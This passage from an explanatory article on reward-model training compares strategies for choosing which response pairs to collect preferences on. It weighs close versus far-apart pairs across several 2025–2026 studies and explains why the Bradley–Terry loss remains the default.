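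Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models, most of all when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality. In one test they paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the chosen responses. When they paired the best with the worst, comparing across prompts made little difference. Pairs picked at random had reward gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary preference data may well consist largely of pairs that are close in quality. However, the annotator was simulated and had no trouble comparing an answer about bread with a poem, which a person might find difficult.

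### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Developers can keep the same formula and choose more useful comparisons to collect, an approach called active learning. Recent papers give conflicting advice about whether to compare responses that are close or far apart, largely because they use the answers for different purposes.

Comparing competitors of similar strength works best for scoring a fixed set of them. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated judgements of 100 items. Their method pairs items with similar results in each round, as a Swiss chess tournament does. Bradley–Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do better than this method did with fewer than 2,500, which is about 86% fewer. But 2,500 comparisons use each item about 50 times, which suits a leaderboard better than a reward model. The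 method also needs the answers from one round before it can plan the next.

A reward model has shared weights instead of a separate score for each item, and this changes which pairs are informative. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) show in *Reviving The Classics* that the information in a comparison is p(1 − p) multiplied by the square of the difference in features. Close pairs have an uncertain outcome but nearly the same features. If the reward depends on one feature with a true weight of 1, the difference in that feature equals the reward gap.

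| Reward gap | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 2.4 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

A comparison is most informative when the gap in reward is about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A comparison at a gap of 0.2 provides only a fortieth as much information. Close pairs are not always this uninformative, because with many features, two responses can be close in reward and still differ in other respects.

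Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing pairs on Anthropic's two datasets, again with a reward model as the annotator. A classical statistical design that maximises this kind of information gave the best and most stable results across three language models. It did even better when they retrained after every 125 answers instead of every 1,000. Retraining that often takes little computation with small reward models, but it requires annotators to work in short rounds.

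Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend asking mostly about near-ties. Their goal is to predict the winner of every pair correctly, so they keep asking about a pair until its confidence interval excludes a gap of zero. Obvious pairs need few questions, so most questions go to close ones. In their example, the pairs share no features, and all have a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap of ε. For d pairs, the number of answers needed grows as d/ε² with an older method that reduces uncertainty equally everywhere, and as d + 1/ε² with theirs. With 100 pairs and ε at 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. They also report better efficiency than existing methods on real preference datasets. This is the right strategy if every pair matters equally, but a mistake on a near-tie does the user little harm. They leave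 open how such accuracy affects the final AI system.

Melikidze and colleagues tested the final system and found that large gaps worked best. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they generated responses from 30 open models and selected two. An AI judge scored both, and the higher-scoring one became the chosen response. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs with DPO and, separately, a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. The gains below are in percentage points over the model they started from. They treat differences of at least 0.8 points in the third column and 2 points in the fourth as significant.

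| How they chose the pair | Responses judged per prompt | Gain, average of four benchmarks | Gain, reward model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be good | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely good, one likely bad | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
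| Large model against small model, no judge | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two methods for finding large gaps produced better systems than training on 60,000 random pairs. The reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match a full dataset, a much smaller reduction. Judging all 30 responses and keeping only the best and worst worked no better than judging a well-chosen pair, which is a reason not to collect long rankings if the developer will use only the top and bottom responses.

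These gains persisted across four sets of prompts and with IPO and another training method, SimPO. The exception was pairing a large model with a small one, shown in the last row of the table, which worked very well with DPO but much less well with IPO and SimPO. More than half of the advantage over random pairs came from a single benchmark, in which an AI judge compares chatbot answers.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage. Its method also favoured large gaps, after first selecting the prompts on which the system was least certain. In tests on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with several AI judges, it did not reliably beat random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The most likely reason for the different result is that both responses came from the system in training, so there were few large gaps, whereas Melikidze and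 colleagues could choose among 30 models of very different ability. Active choice helped in one case, where a small model trained on random pairs sometimes collapsed and lost almost ten points of benchmark accuracy on average.

### Gains, costs and the survival of the default

The easiest changes to make have modest effects. Scaling the loss requires only grades that annotators often give anyway, a tie model adds one parameter, and the general preference model adds a small output layer. None of these improved results much with strong base models, and the gains on RewardBench were hard to detect in finished systems. Active learning can help much more, but only with a varied supply of responses, which developers must pay to generate.

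Other decisions can matter far more than the loss. Wang and colleagues used one reward model to train the same system with two reinforcement learning algorithms. The system scored 58.6 on Arena Hard when trained with PPO and 85.0 with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. The three versions of the DPO loss had differed by 0.3 points. A developer who can run only a few experiments would reasonably use them to test something other than the loss.

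Many of the alternatives also use Bradley–Terry in some form. The scaled loss and the tie models modify it, the general preference model includes it as a special case, and Melikidze and colleagues train their reward models with it. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos say they do not mean to replace it. Better ways of choosing pairs therefore make Bradley–Terry more useful rather than replace it.

The experiments on active learning and order-only rewards used AI or simulated annotators, which do not get tired or lose track of a long list. This leaves an important gap in the evidence, because the results do not show whether people judge pairs more reliably than they rank. They also give a reason, unrelated to human limits, to keep the Bradley–Terry formula. A lack of alternatives cannot explain its continued use, at least for ties, because the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models were about fifty years old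 when Christiano and colleagues chose to count a tie as half a win for each side.
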